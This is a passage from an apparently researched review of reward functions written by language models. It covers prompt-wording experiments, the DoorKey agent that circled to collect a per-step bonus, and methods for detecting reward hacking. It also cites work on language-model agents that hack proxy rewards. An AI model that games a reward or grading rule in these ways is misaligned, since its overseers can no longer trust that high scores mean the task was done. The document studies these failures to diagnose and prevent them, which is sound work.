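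Their experiment with five reward functions and five training seeds separates the two sources of variation more cleanly. The functions explain the variation if some do well with every seed and others do badly with every seed, and the seeds explain it if every function does well with the same seeds and badly with the rest. The remaining variation includes cases where a function works only with particular seeds. They repeated this on KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid puzzle, and on two tasks with simulated bodies. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to move forward.

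| Task | Share of variation due to the reward function (95% interval) | Due to the training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70%) | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63%) | 30% | 63% |

All five functions came from the same prompt, so the 96% measures how much Haiku's drafts vary under one prompt, not the effect of prompting. The experiment didn't test whether a different wording would make the drafts better or worse. The intervals are also very wide, and on every task except DoorKey they include the possibility that the choice of function makes no difference.

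This variation determines how large a test of wording has to be. Suppose that an experimenter trains agents on ten drafts from each of three paraphrases, and that the paraphrases have no effect whatsoever. With a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which is what Haiku's one-shot drafts produced on DoorKey, each average is uncertain by 47.3/√10, or about 15 points. The best and worst of the three averages will typically be about 25 points apart by chance. The usual statistic for judging such a gap is

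F = n × (variance of the wordings' averages) / (average variance within one wording)

where n is the number of drafts per wording. F is close to 1 on average if the wording has no effect, and much larger if it has a strong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points between two wordings, at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate, the experimenter needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 47.3² / 20² ≈ 88

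drafts of each. Most of the experiments below used between three and ten.

Generating the drafts costs little. Wang and colleagues estimate that 466 calls to three language models cost them $9.49, or about two cents a call. Training an agent on every draft takes much longer, but an experimenter could start by comparing the code. For example, they could easily count how many drafts from each wording give a bonus at every step, or score each draft against a known intended reward on recorded behaviour.

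### Telling the model more about the goal

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for three simulators and scored them against known intended rewards. The simulators model a pandemic, a diabetic patient who needs insulin, and a highway with a fleet of autonomous cars, and each has two intended rewards. Every prompt named the task and listed what the program could observe. Some prompts also included either a realistic or a privileged description of the goal. The team drew three reward functions from each prompt and scored them with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the function ranks trajectories exactly as the intended reward does. They did not train agents on the functions.

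The description made the biggest difference on the second insulin goal, where the intended reward is mostly about saving money. It subtracts 0.32 for each unit of insulin and about 0.13 for each reading of dangerously low blood sugar, with an enormous penalty if the patient dies and no penalty for high blood sugar in itself. No model could guess this from the task alone, because a bare request to give a diabetic patient insulin suggests that the aim is healthy blood sugar. Without a description, the average score was around zero or lower. It was 0.79 (standard error 0.14) with the realistic description and 0.84 (standard error 0.12) with the privileged one.

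On the first insulin goal, which does reward healthy blood sugar, descriptions hardly helped. The averages were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the privileged one, with standard errors between 0.17 and 0.29. The general aim was easy to guess, but the formula was not. As long as the patient lives, the intended reward subtracts this amount at every step:

10 × [3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² + 10u

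Here b is the blood sugar reading and u is the insulin dose. The penalty on blood sugar is zero at about 139 milligrams per decilitre and grows along a particular curve on either side. Neither description gives this zero point or the curve, although the privileged one includes the correct relative weights of the squared risk and the insulin.

The two pandemic goals come close to a controlled comparison, because their formulas differ by a single term. Both subtract 10 times the share of the population in critical condition, up to 0.1 per step for strict rules, and 0.02 for each stage by which the rules change. (The paper's one-line summary of the second goal, as encouraging strict and steady rules, is misleading, since the formula penalises strictness too.) The first goal adds a penalty for tightening the rules by a stage when infections are low. If ρ is the share of the population that is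 infected, critical or dead, the penalty is

10 × ((0.005 − ρ)/0.005)²

whenever ρ is below 0.5%, and zero otherwise. On the goal without this term, Gemini's reward functions scored 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the privileged one. On the goal with it, no prompt brought the average as high as 0.4, and with the privileged description the average was within about one standard error of zero.

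The size of the penalties suggests why one term could do so much damage. The penalty for tightening the rules when nobody is infected is 10 points, as much as for 100 steps under the strictest rules, and an episode has only 192 steps. The penalty falls to 2.5 points with 0.25% infected and to zero with 0.5%. The privileged description gives the relative weights of all four terms correctly, but it describes the cut-off only as "negligible or very low". Gemini therefore had to invent the cut-off and the curve for a term that can outweigh all the others. This is probably the main reason for the failure, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't trace it through the generated code.

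The traffic goals fit the same pattern. One is the average speed of all vehicles, and its score rose from 0.67 without a description to 0.94 with the realistic description and 1.00 with the privileged one. The other combines speed with safe gaps and smooth driving, each with its own threshold, and the two descriptions led to scores of only 0.27 and 0.17. A description seems to help a great deal when it specifies what to count, and much less when the ranking depends on thresholds and curves that ordinary language leaves out, though six goals are too few to be confident about this.

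More detail did not reliably help. Compared with the realistic description, the privileged one raised the average on the second insulin goal and the average-speed goal but lowered it on three others. Some of the error may also come from the descriptions. The realistic text for the harder traffic goal describes safety as "the absolute baseline" and includes a warning against tailgating, but the intended reward weights safe gaps a tenth as much as speed. A model that followed this text literally would give the gaps too much weight.

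Three drafts per prompt is a very small sample. A standard error of 0.29 implies a standard deviation of 0.29 × √3, or about 0.5, so the three drafts for the first insulin goal with the realistic description must have been far apart. The improvement on the second insulin goal is more than twice its standard error and is worth taking seriously, but most of the differences between the two kinds of description are not. There was also only one text of each kind per goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of its phrasing, or show whether the same information in other words would have led to a different reward.

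### Asking for comparisons instead of code

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address this by not asking the language model for the weights. Their method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), starts with a conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The two copies follow a fixed sequence of prompts to list aims that people might have, discard those the available data can't measure, and write each remaining aim as a short Python function. They also guess the range each of these features could cover over a whole episode.

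The program then draws imagined episodes at random from those ranges. An imagined episode is only a list of totals, such as few critical cases and a long lockdown, and it need not be physically possible. A person or a language model picks the better of two imagined episodes that differ in at most two features. Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose that an episode loses *a* points for every thousand critical cases and *b* points for every week of lockdown. Someone who prefers 2,000 cases with ten weeks of lockdown to 3,000 cases with four weeks has revealed that

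2a + 10b < 3a + 4b

so *a* must be more than 6*b*. Asking next whether *a* is more than 5*b* would be a waste of a question. In the version that treats answers as free of error, the program looks for a pair whose order is still in doubt, and among those candidates it picks the one on which the remaining possible weights disagree the most.

To test EARS with good answers, the team used the intended reward to judge 2,000 pairs, with some random mistakes. EARS scored 0.73 on the pandemic goal where direct prompting had failed, and 0.74 on the first insulin goal.

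In another version, Gemini judged the pairs itself, without the intended reward, by majority vote over three queries and using only the written description. On the first insulin goal, this raised the score from 0.27 with direct prompting to 0.85 for the realistic description, and from 0.21 to 0.84 for the privileged one. Since the model and the description were the same, Gemini must have been able to work out most of what mattered from the text and its general knowledge. Direct prompting scored lower because Gemini had to turn all of this into a formula in a single step.

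The weights may be only part of the explanation, because EARS also changes how the model chooses its features, which affect the score. When the imagined episodes were written in terms of the simulator's raw observations, and the pairs were still judged by the intended reward, the score on the first insulin goal dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. EARS also failed on the harder traffic goal with the realistic description, scoring around zero compared with 0.27 for direct prompting. It also needs many more calls to the language model.

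The earlier paper *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes a method that invents behaviours and asks a user to label them with rewards. The method first needs a model, trained on recorded data, of how the environment responds to actions. EARS does not need this model, but it asks about episodes that could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can answer such questions sensibly.

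### Changing the description of the environment

Wang and colleagues varied what the prompt tells the model about the environment and kept the goal the same. Their basic prompt contains the task, a compact summary of the available variables and some design constraints. The fuller prompt, described earlier, has complete documentation and design advice. Under the basic prompt, misunderstandings of the environment were one of two recurring faults in the reward code. Some functions mixed up the action numbers, and others read variables that the documentation didn't mention. Under the fuller prompt, automatic checks found no such mistakes in the functions that the team evaluated. The fuller prompt did affect the code, although the team doesn't report how common these mistakes were under the basic prompt.

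The effect on training is less clear. With one draft in each of ten runs, Haiku's average success on DoorKey was 58.3% under the basic prompt and 79.2% under the fuller one. On KeyCorridor it was 31.2% and 52.1%. Both gains are 20.9 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 20 points on DoorKey and 18 on KeyCorridor, so chance could easily produce gains of this size. The fuller prompt also adds both documentation and design advice, so even a solid gain wouldn't show which of them had helped.

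Changing the language model may matter at least as much as changing the prompt. Given the same fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5 averaged 84.2% on KeyCorridor and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.7%, compared with Haiku's 52.1%. On DoorKey, DeepSeek's ten drafts averaged 99.5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, while Haiku's had a standard deviation of 41.8. A sample size that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another. If a model's drafts nearly always succeed, success rates could still show that new wording does harm, but not that it helps.

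Wang and colleagues' most surprising result came from removing event text, the phrases their software uses to report events such as the agent opening a door. Reward code can search for these phrases. The team deleted them from both the prompt and the running environment, then compared five runs with the text to five without it. These runs included up to three rounds of revision after short training trials, so the results do not measure first drafts alone. Without event text, success fell by 2.2 percentage points on DoorKey but rose from 55.2% to 86.8% on KeyCorridor. The team inspected the code and found that event text could lead to over-specific rules, while functions written without it relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying.

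The results are too noisy to show that models write better rewards when they know less. The 55.2% average with event text comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, so its standard error is about 18 points. The 31.6-point gain from removing the text is therefore at most 1.7 standard errors, and that figure assumes the runs without event text didn't vary at all. The main experiment also included event text, and it averaged 86.7% over ten runs. The same condition thus produced two averages 31.5 points apart, a gap about as large as the apparent effect of removing the text.

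### Single phrases in two older experiments

Two studies from 2024 show the effect of small changes in a prompt's wording, although the language models they used are long out of date. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) had GPT-4 write a reward function and then rank a robot's attempts at the task, and they used the ranking to adjust the function's weights. When the task was to "open the cabinet drawer", GPT-4 treated "open" as a yes-or-no condition. Among the attempts that moved the drawer, its top choice had a well-aligned gripper but barely opened the drawer, while a lower-ranked attempt opened it about seven times as far. Changing the wording to "as much as possible" helped remove the ambiguity.

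Zeng and colleagues conclude that language models tend to read phrases like "open the drawer" more literally than people, who assume that further is better. They give one example and no count, so readers can't tell how often this happened. The misreading affected GPT-4's ranking rather than the code it had written, but it could still have affected the reward because the ranking determined the weights.

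Other faults in the code have nothing to do with the request. Zeng and colleagues' sample reward for opening a drawer has one term for alignment and another for approaching the handle. Both equal minus the distance to the handle, so the reward counts distance twice and does not measure alignment. Nearly all the weights are 1.0. They also recount that GPT-4, asked to make a four-legged robot moonwalk, set the target height of the robot's torso at 0.3 metres. When questioned further, it replied that the number was arbitrary, so rewording the request would not have produced a better one.

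*DrEureka* (2024) comes closer to tracing how a phrase in the prompt affects the robot's behavior. The system writes reward functions for robots that train in simulation and then operate in the real world, and its prompt normally includes a safety instruction. In one comparison, the team removed that instruction. The only safety term in the resulting reward function was a generic one for smooth movement. Without the instruction, the robot ran faster in simulation but fell face-first at the starting line in the real world.

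A safety instruction adds a requirement, so the person who writes it should want different code. The comparison therefore shows how much worse the result can be when a prompt leaves out a requirement, but it doesn't test whether two equivalent wordings would lead to different rewards. It also compares only one final reward function with another. Many drafts written without the instruction would be needed to measure how often the language model includes proper safety terms anyway.

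### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Tests that reword a request for reward code without changing its meaning are hard to find. Comparisons of prompts in different human languages, or with different example rewards, seem even rarer. The closest recent work is on related kinds of output.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, had a language model write cost functions, which label each state as safe or unsafe. They tell the model to be more conservative than the stated safety rule. Because "conservative" is vague, they also measure the share of recorded safe states that a draft labels as unsafe, and have the model rewrite the function if that share falls outside a chosen range. This correction would hide most effects of wording in the final version, but the share for first drafts would be a good measure of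 how far "conservative" shifts the code compared with "cautious" or "careful".

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) tested prompts that asked language models to reason step by step. The models generated samples for digital health programmes, and the researchers estimated rewards from those samples. The step-by-step prompts tended to make the estimates worse in one study, but in another they improved the estimates for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. If such effects also occur in reward code, a prompt that improves results for one model on one task could easily make them worse for another model or task.

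Proper paraphrase tests exist for language models that act as agents themselves, but their results differ widely. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played games in which the moral choice conflicts with the profitable one. Three paraphrases of the prompt, with five runs each, changed the measures of behaviour by only about two percentage points on average. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed language models in simulated public services and used ten runs for each rewording. In an education scenario, one model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference with ten runs.

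The contrast may arise from how much the prompts left open. The games had defined choices and payoffs, whereas the prompts in *Read and Ignore* let the agents do as they liked or gave them no goal. If so, wording should matter most when a request for a reward function leaves the goal vague, as "set lockdown regulations" does, and least for a puzzle like DoorKey, where the environment already defines success. This is still a guess, and testing it would require sampling enough reward functions from several paraphrases of each kind of request.

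## Training runs in which agents followed the written reward instead of the task

The clearest case of an agent exploiting a reward written by a language model is the DoorKey agent that walked in circles to collect Haiku's bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. With the discount factor that Wang and colleagues used, circling earned more discounted reward than solving the puzzle, even accounting for the turns the agent has to make and the way the puzzle's final reward shrinks with time.

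MiniGrid pays less for slow solutions. The Farama Foundation, which maintains it, gives the reward for reaching the goal as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) puts the limit for the eight-by-eight puzzle at 640 steps. Assume that Wang and colleagues kept this limit, that Haiku's function passed on the puzzle's own reward, and, for the moment, that every step is a forward step. Reaching the goal at step 50 then pays 0.93, which lowers the return for that solution from 1.40, the figure for a flat reward of 1, to 1.36. An agent that never finishes still collects about 2.

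Under this reward, an agent always gets a higher return by finishing later. In one layout, an agent that takes the direct route finishes in 18 steps and gets a return of 1.15, while one that finishes at step 200 gets 1.83. MiniGrid's formula encourages quick solutions, but a bonus of just 0.02 points reverses that incentive.

Real agents also have to turn, which earns nothing. Imagine the agent one step from the goal. Stepping onto it pays the final reward and ends the episode. Staying away keeps the bonuses coming, and if f is the share of later steps that go forward, those bonuses are worth

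0.02 × f × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 1.98f

At step 50, circling earns more than the 0.93 for reaching the goal whenever f, the fraction of actions that are forward steps, is above 0.47. The tightest possible circle alternates one step with one turn, so f is 0.5 and circling earns slightly more than the goal. A loop around a four-by-four block has 12 steps and four turns and earns 1.49. The agent may not have found the best exploit, because if the code rewards choosing "forward" even when a wall blocks the way, it could earn still more by pushing against a wall forever.

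Several small changes would make the goal pay more than the loop:

- Pay the bonus only once. Finishing at step 50 is then worth about 0.59 and circling 0.02.
- Pay it only for cells the agent hasn't visited before, so that the supply of bonuses runs out.
- Cut it below about 0.009 per step. (Haiku's bonus for holding the key, in another draft, was 0.01.)
- Raise the reward at the goal above 2.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would also work in theory, since the endless bonuses would then be worth only 0.18. But a goal 50 steps away would be worth about 0.005, which would have little effect on what the agent learns. These changes make finding the goal worthwhile, but none guarantees that the agent will find it.

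The circling agent succeeded about 5% of the time, far below the 100% that agents reached with a hand-written reward but no worse than the 2.3% they reached with no added reward. The bonus led the agent to spend the training run on something other than the task, but it didn't take away a skill the agent would otherwise have had.

### Three faults in the code

Wang and colleagues sorted the faulty first drafts from Haiku into three types. They classify the forward-step bonus as reward flooding, in which bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. Semantic or API misunderstanding covers the mixed-up action numbers and undocumented variables that appeared under the basic prompt. Weak shaping means that the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. Flooding and misunderstanding recurred, while weak shaping was rarer and harder to distinguish from training that had simply failed.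 They give no counts, so the list can help readers recognize these faults but not estimate how often they occur.

These types describe the code, and one can easily lead to another. Suppose a model mistakes the action numbers for compass directions and gives a bonus for action 0, as if it moved the agent across the room. Action 0 is a left turn, so an agent trained on that function could learn to spin on the spot. A misunderstanding in the code would then produce flooding in the training run.

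The size of a bonus is a poor predictor of which fault it will cause. In their revision prompt, Wang and colleagues warn the model that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, but a bonus one-fifth that size made the agent go in circles.

### Tasks where the generated reward did worse than none

On some tasks, agents trained on Haiku's first draft of a reward did worse than agents trained on the task's own reward. The table gives average success over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets, for agents trained on each of these rewards and on one that people wrote and tuned.

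| Task | No added reward | Haiku's first draft | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% (23.7) | 38.2% (19.3) | 63.1% (15.6) |
| FourRooms | 27.2% (4.2) | 19.9% (6.5) | 17.7% (2.9) |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% (0.4) | 85.3% (31.4) | 99.9% (0.3) |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% (5.3) | 31.2% (37.1) | 29.2% (17.8) |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% (0.3) | 15.8% (7.8) | 18.9% (5.2) |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% (0.7) | 7.4% (5.0) | 6.5% (3.1) |
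| Reacher | 65.0% (7.6) | 77.0% (4.1) | 75.4% (6.6) |

In LavaGap, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and Haiku's reward function drafts lowered its score by 26 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though more likely than those figures suggest because LavaGap is the worst result among 13 tasks. The loss on FourRooms, where the agent has to find its way between rooms, is smaller but about three times its standard error. On the small version of DoorKey, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

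The hand-written reward did at least as badly as the language models' rewards in FourRooms, so the result there doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. The task has no key or door to serve as an obvious milestone, so any bonus is a guess about which way the agent should go. LavaGap is more worrying because the hand-written reward did no harm there, while Haiku's rewards did on average. One possible cause is a penalty for being near lava, which would also discourage the agent from passing through the gap, but the success rates can't confirm this.

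Agents almost never succeed on UnlockPickup without an added reward, so adding one can't visibly lower their performance (a floor effect). An added reward can only hurt where the agent was already learning. Haiku's drafts lowered the average in three of the four tasks in the table where it clearly was, all but Reacher. People naturally want generated rewards for tasks that agents can't learn without them, but testing only on those tasks will make the rewards look safer than they are.

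### Telling an exploited reward from other failures

A low success rate can mean that the agent is exploiting the reward, that the reward is too weak to teach anything, that the code contains a mistake, or that the reward is good but training failed to find the behaviour it encourages. The cause matters because larger bonuses may fix a weak reward but will make exploitation worse.

The usual sign of exploitation is a proxy return that climbs during training while success stays flat. Wang and colleagues turned this into an automatic check after each 500-episode trial. Their software warns of possible reward hacking if the average return is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, and of weak shaping if the average return is below 0.1 and success is below 10%. They rightly describe the hacking rule as a heuristic, not proof. An untrained agent that picks among the seven actions at random takes about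 91 forward steps in a 640-step episode. The forward-step bonus gives it 1.8 points, enough to trigger the hacking warning. An agent that collects 0.2 for the key in every episode but never opens the door triggers neither warning.

The rule for identifying reward hacking fails completely on tasks that have no goal to complete. Hopper, a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, are supposed to keep moving forward, and the software recorded their success rate as zero. As a result, the rule classified any decent return as hacking.

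A more reliable test is to record one good attempt at the task, from a person or a scripted solution, and score it with the reward function and the discount factor used in training. That score is then compared with the trained agent's. If the agent fails at the task but scores higher than the good attempt, the reward is hackable, and longer training won't fix it. This happens in DoorKey, where solving the task at step 50 earns up to 1.36 and walking around a four-by-four block earns 1.49. If the good attempt scores higher, the reward at least ranks these two attempts correctly, and the agent hasn't learned to do the better one.

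Replaying the good attempt also catches many coding errors. The bonus for opening the door should appear at the step when the door opens. If it never appears, or appears when the agent turns left, the code is wrong. Replaying the attempt is a stricter check than running the function on dummy inputs.

Telling whether the reward was weak or the training failed requires more runs. If the same function succeeds with other random seeds or longer training, the reward was good enough. After 1,000 episodes, the Hopper robot's average return was 453 with its standard reward and 485 with Haiku's first drafts, with standard deviations of about 100 in both cases. Another 600 episodes of training on the standard reward raised the return to 882. Someone who saw only the earlier results might have tried to improve the reward function when the robot only needed more training.

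Watching a recording of the agent also helps, because it immediately shows circling that an average return doesn't reveal. *RDA* (2026) uses a model to analyse the recorded behaviour.

### Terms that go along with success but don't produce it

Some harmful reward terms are harder to spot than the forward-step bonus because they look sensible. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. For a task that required opening a pair of scissors, the model included a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting that reward without completing the task.

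For a task where two hands lift a pot, the language model rewarded the pot's upward speed. Training collapsed, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the term being a noisy signal and a poor measure of progress, even though upward speed accompanies lifting. If the reward is upward speed minus downward speed, its sum over an episode is the height gained, so bobbing the pot up and down adds nothing. A reward that ignored downward speed would keep accumulating for as long as the agent bobbed the pot.

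They call this problem causal confounding. A confounder here is a variable that accompanies success without causing it, which is a looser meaning than the statistical one, a hidden common cause of two things. A language model is prone to rewarding such variables because it picks reward terms by their association with the words of the task.

Yang and colleagues also estimate how often rewards fail in each way, which Wang and colleagues do not. Of the functions that *Eureka*'s search produced, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal, so that reward and success both stayed near zero, and 10.4% let agents score highly while failing. With URDP, a newer search method, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. Useless rewards were at least twice as common as exploited ones with both methods. Both methods revise their rewards using training results, so these are not rates for first drafts. Yang and colleagues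 give no counts or intervals for the percentages, and the line between the two categories depends on what counts as a high score.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which reward terms matter. On 14 of the tasks, they trained agents with many different weightings of the terms and recorded how success changed. From these results and recordings of the movements, they built a map of which variables influence success. They then added the map to the prompt, with an instruction to set the weight of every term that has no path to success to zero. On the six remaining tasks, the average success rate was 85%, compared with 9% when DeepSeek drew up the map itself from the task description and the list of available variables.

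This is strong evidence that the model hadn't identified which variables mattered, since both versions wrote the code in the same way. But the result somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a bad map forces the model to delete useful terms it might otherwise have kept. The 9% figure therefore isn't a fair estimate of how the model performs without a bad map. The method generated 16 candidate functions for each task, and a randomly chosen one would probably do worse than the best.

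A smaller test involved no training. The team recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks on a remotely controlled real robot, then paired successes with failures and checked how often a reward gave the success the higher average score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. DeepSeek's unaided rewards were right 62.5% of the time for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors. With so few recordings, chance alone moves these figures by about eight points, so none is clearly better than guessing. With the map in the prompt, all three were above 94%.

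These rewards couldn't distinguish a lifted pot from a dropped one, which is hard to reconcile with the successes of *Text2Reward* and *Eureka* on similar tasks. The difference may arise partly because a reward can guide an agent through the early stages of a task and still rank finished attempts poorly. Rewarding an agent for bringing its hands close to the pot helps early in training, but people controlling a robot remotely bring its hands close to the pot even when they fail.

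### Success with rough movements

A reward can also specify the task correctly but leave out how the agent should behave while doing it. A student project from a Stanford reinforcement learning course looked for this problem in rewards that GPT-4o wrote for two simulated tasks, picking up an object and sliding one to a target. The project's numbers are only illustrative because it is coursework on an old model and doesn't report how much results varied across training runs.

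With a refined reward, the arm placed the object correctly in 52% of test episodes. The students then added a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy, and success rose to 93%. The rate of abrupt changes in motion also rose, from 24.4% to 57.5%, which would probably outweigh the gain if the object were fragile. Measuring only success would have missed this problem. The reward didn't penalize jerky movement, so the agent had no incentive to avoid it.

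Penalising fast and jerky movements directly made the arm move more smoothly on the sliding task and barely changed success (62%, compared with 64%). On the pick-up task, the same penalties reduced success to 3%. The reward still had a 0.99 correlation with success because the rare successful episodes stood out. The reward ranked episodes correctly, but the agent couldn't learn from it, which is a different problem from exploitation.

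The project's main example of misalignment is less convincing. GPT-4o's first reward for sliding was minus the distance to the target, minus a hundredth of the size of the arm's action. The success rate was 14%, and the correlation between reward and success was only 0.28. The best score goes to an object resting on the target with the arm still, so the agent had nothing to gain from stopping short, even though, as the students point out, a near miss earns almost as much as a hit. The low correlation may also partly reflect luck, since episodes with a nearby target start with a better score whatever the arm does. By the replay test, this looks more like a reward that gave the agent too little guidance than one the agent exploited.

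### Stronger agents and rewards written by people

Agents found loopholes in reward functions long before language models began writing them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who built them, 16 of them newly told by the researchers themselves. It describes reward loopholes as a routine discovery in reinforcement learning. The collection can't show how often agents exploit them, because it leaves out runs where the agent did as expected.

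The most systematic study of this problem with human-written rewards is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators. Three simulate traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, as in the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and the fourth is an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and measured the effect on the intended reward.

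The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. One traffic task was meant to reward short average journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway by slowing the others slightly, while large networks learned to keep the merging car stopped on the ramp permanently. For example, if 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second when nobody merges and at 28 when somebody does, letting the car in gives an average of 28 across all 21 cars. Keeping it on the ramp gives 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6, so this earns a higher proxy reward even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

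The small network drove sensibly only because it hadn't learned to exploit the reward. A team that tested the reward only with that network would have had no warning of the problem.

The length of training mattered as well as the size of the network. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement led to improvement at first, then to a decline as training continued. Pan and colleagues' summary of the nine cases lists a proxy of this kind as harmless, apparently because the summary reflects the tests of network size rather than training length.

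They sort the flaws by origin. A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological error measures the right idea with the wrong variable, such as speed in place of journey time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic on the highway but not on the side streets. They report that the intended reward dropped in one of the four cases of misweighting, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine hand-picked rewards can't establish a rule, but they suggest that anyone reviewing a language model's reward code should check what it measures before checking the weights. The scissors reward, which rewarded the agent if the scissors were open at all when the task was to open them properly, would count as an ontological error.

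Some cases were ambiguous. In the pandemic simulator, the flawed reward left out political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions before hospitals filled up, and kept both hospital use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept strict rules with few visible infections, but many epidemiologists would call it good policy. Whether the agent exploited the reward depends on whether the intended reward should include political cost. On one Atari proxy, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the intended reward, although some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level and let them collect points for staying alive.

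An obvious next experiment would be to train small and large agents on the same rewards written by a language model and see how many of those rewards still produce the intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues' experiments leave this question open, since they trained their agents on ordinary processors for only a few thousand episodes. Recent work on other kinds of agent is not reassuring. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid worlds, originally built for testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents, so that language models could act in them. It attributes the reward hacking it found to capable models optimising proxy goals, rather than to particular training choices. However, those proxies came with the test environments, so the result concerns only the training stage, not reward writing.

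One defence is to avoid relying on a single reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the intended reward. The agent then has less reason to exploit one proxy if doing so scores badly under others. Several reward functions drafted by one language model would be a convenient set, but, as with averaging, training on all of them won't remove an error they share.

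### Grading rules for other language models

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves, which requires a way to score their answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score can come from a model trained on people's preferences, from fixed rules such as running a program's tests, or from another language model acting as a judge. The paper also mentions a method in which one language model supplies the grading rules and another checks whether an answer satisfies them. This method is the closest counterpart to a written reward function, since a model decides what earns points before training begins.

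The arithmetic of the forward-step bonus also applies to language model training, with some changes. There is usually no discounting, and the score normally arrives once, at the end of the answer. The model can't collect points forever, but a longer answer can contain more of whatever earns points. Suppose a rule gives one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for each relevant example. A wrong answer with 15 examples then scores 1.5, while a correct answer with three scores 1.3. Capping the examples at three would fix this, for the same reason that a one-time bonus fixes DoorKey.

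Checking the rules is harder than checking reward code. A simulator can report whether the door is open, but "relevant" is a matter of judgement, and the judging model can be wrong even if the rule is right. The trained model can then exploit flaws in the rule or mistakes by the judging model.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses a problem like that of the scissors and the pot. A scoring model trained on people's preferences may learn to favour features that merely accompany good answers. To prevent this, the method uses a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer good. It then creates pairs of answers that differ in just one of these qualities, and pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and should score the same. Training on these pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of scoring models, by up to 5.4%, with larger gains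 on safety and reasoning questions.

A language model's judgment of what matters helped here, whereas DeepSeek's map of what matters in robot manipulation was nearly useless. This is probably because language models are trained on far more text about what makes an explanation accurate or complete than about which of a robot hand's many variables matter for lifting a pot off a table. The methods also used the model's judgment differently. The robot method deleted any reward term that the map left out, while the rubric method only added training examples to a scorer that still learned from human preferences. The reported gains are in the scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and training a model to maximize that scorer's ratings would push it toward answers that were not in the test.

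## A simulated health programme that shows both stages

When a reward function decides who gets help, a mistake in it takes help from some people and gives it to others, whereas an agent that exploits a bad reward in a grid puzzle harms nobody. Two linked studies had a language model write such reward functions for a health charity in India, entirely in simulation. They trace how the wording of a request affects who would get a phone call. Errors occur at both stages, and some of the requests also contain conflicting demands.

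### Deciding whom to phone

The charity, ARMMAN, sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly automated voice message about preventive care. Some stop listening. A live call from a health worker can get a mother to listen again, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call.

Researchers model this as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each mother is one arm, a small decision process with two states: s = 1 if she listened to more than 30 seconds of the latest message, and s = 0 if she didn't. Each week the planner picks a limited number of mothers to call, and a call changes a mother's chance of listening the following week. The bandit is "restless" because mothers also start and stop listening when nobody calls them.

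The old reward is s, which gives one point for each mother who is listening. ARMMAN already schedules real calls this way. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of five years of that work, lists steering with a language model only as recent research.

Favouring a group means giving its members more points than other mothers. A common planning method ranks mothers by their Whittle index, the extra reward for not calling a mother that would make calling and not calling her equally good. If a mother earns no points while she isn't listening, doubling her reward for listening doubles her index. A mother who earns 2 points for listening is therefore called before one who earns 1 point, unless a call would do more than twice as much for the second mother.

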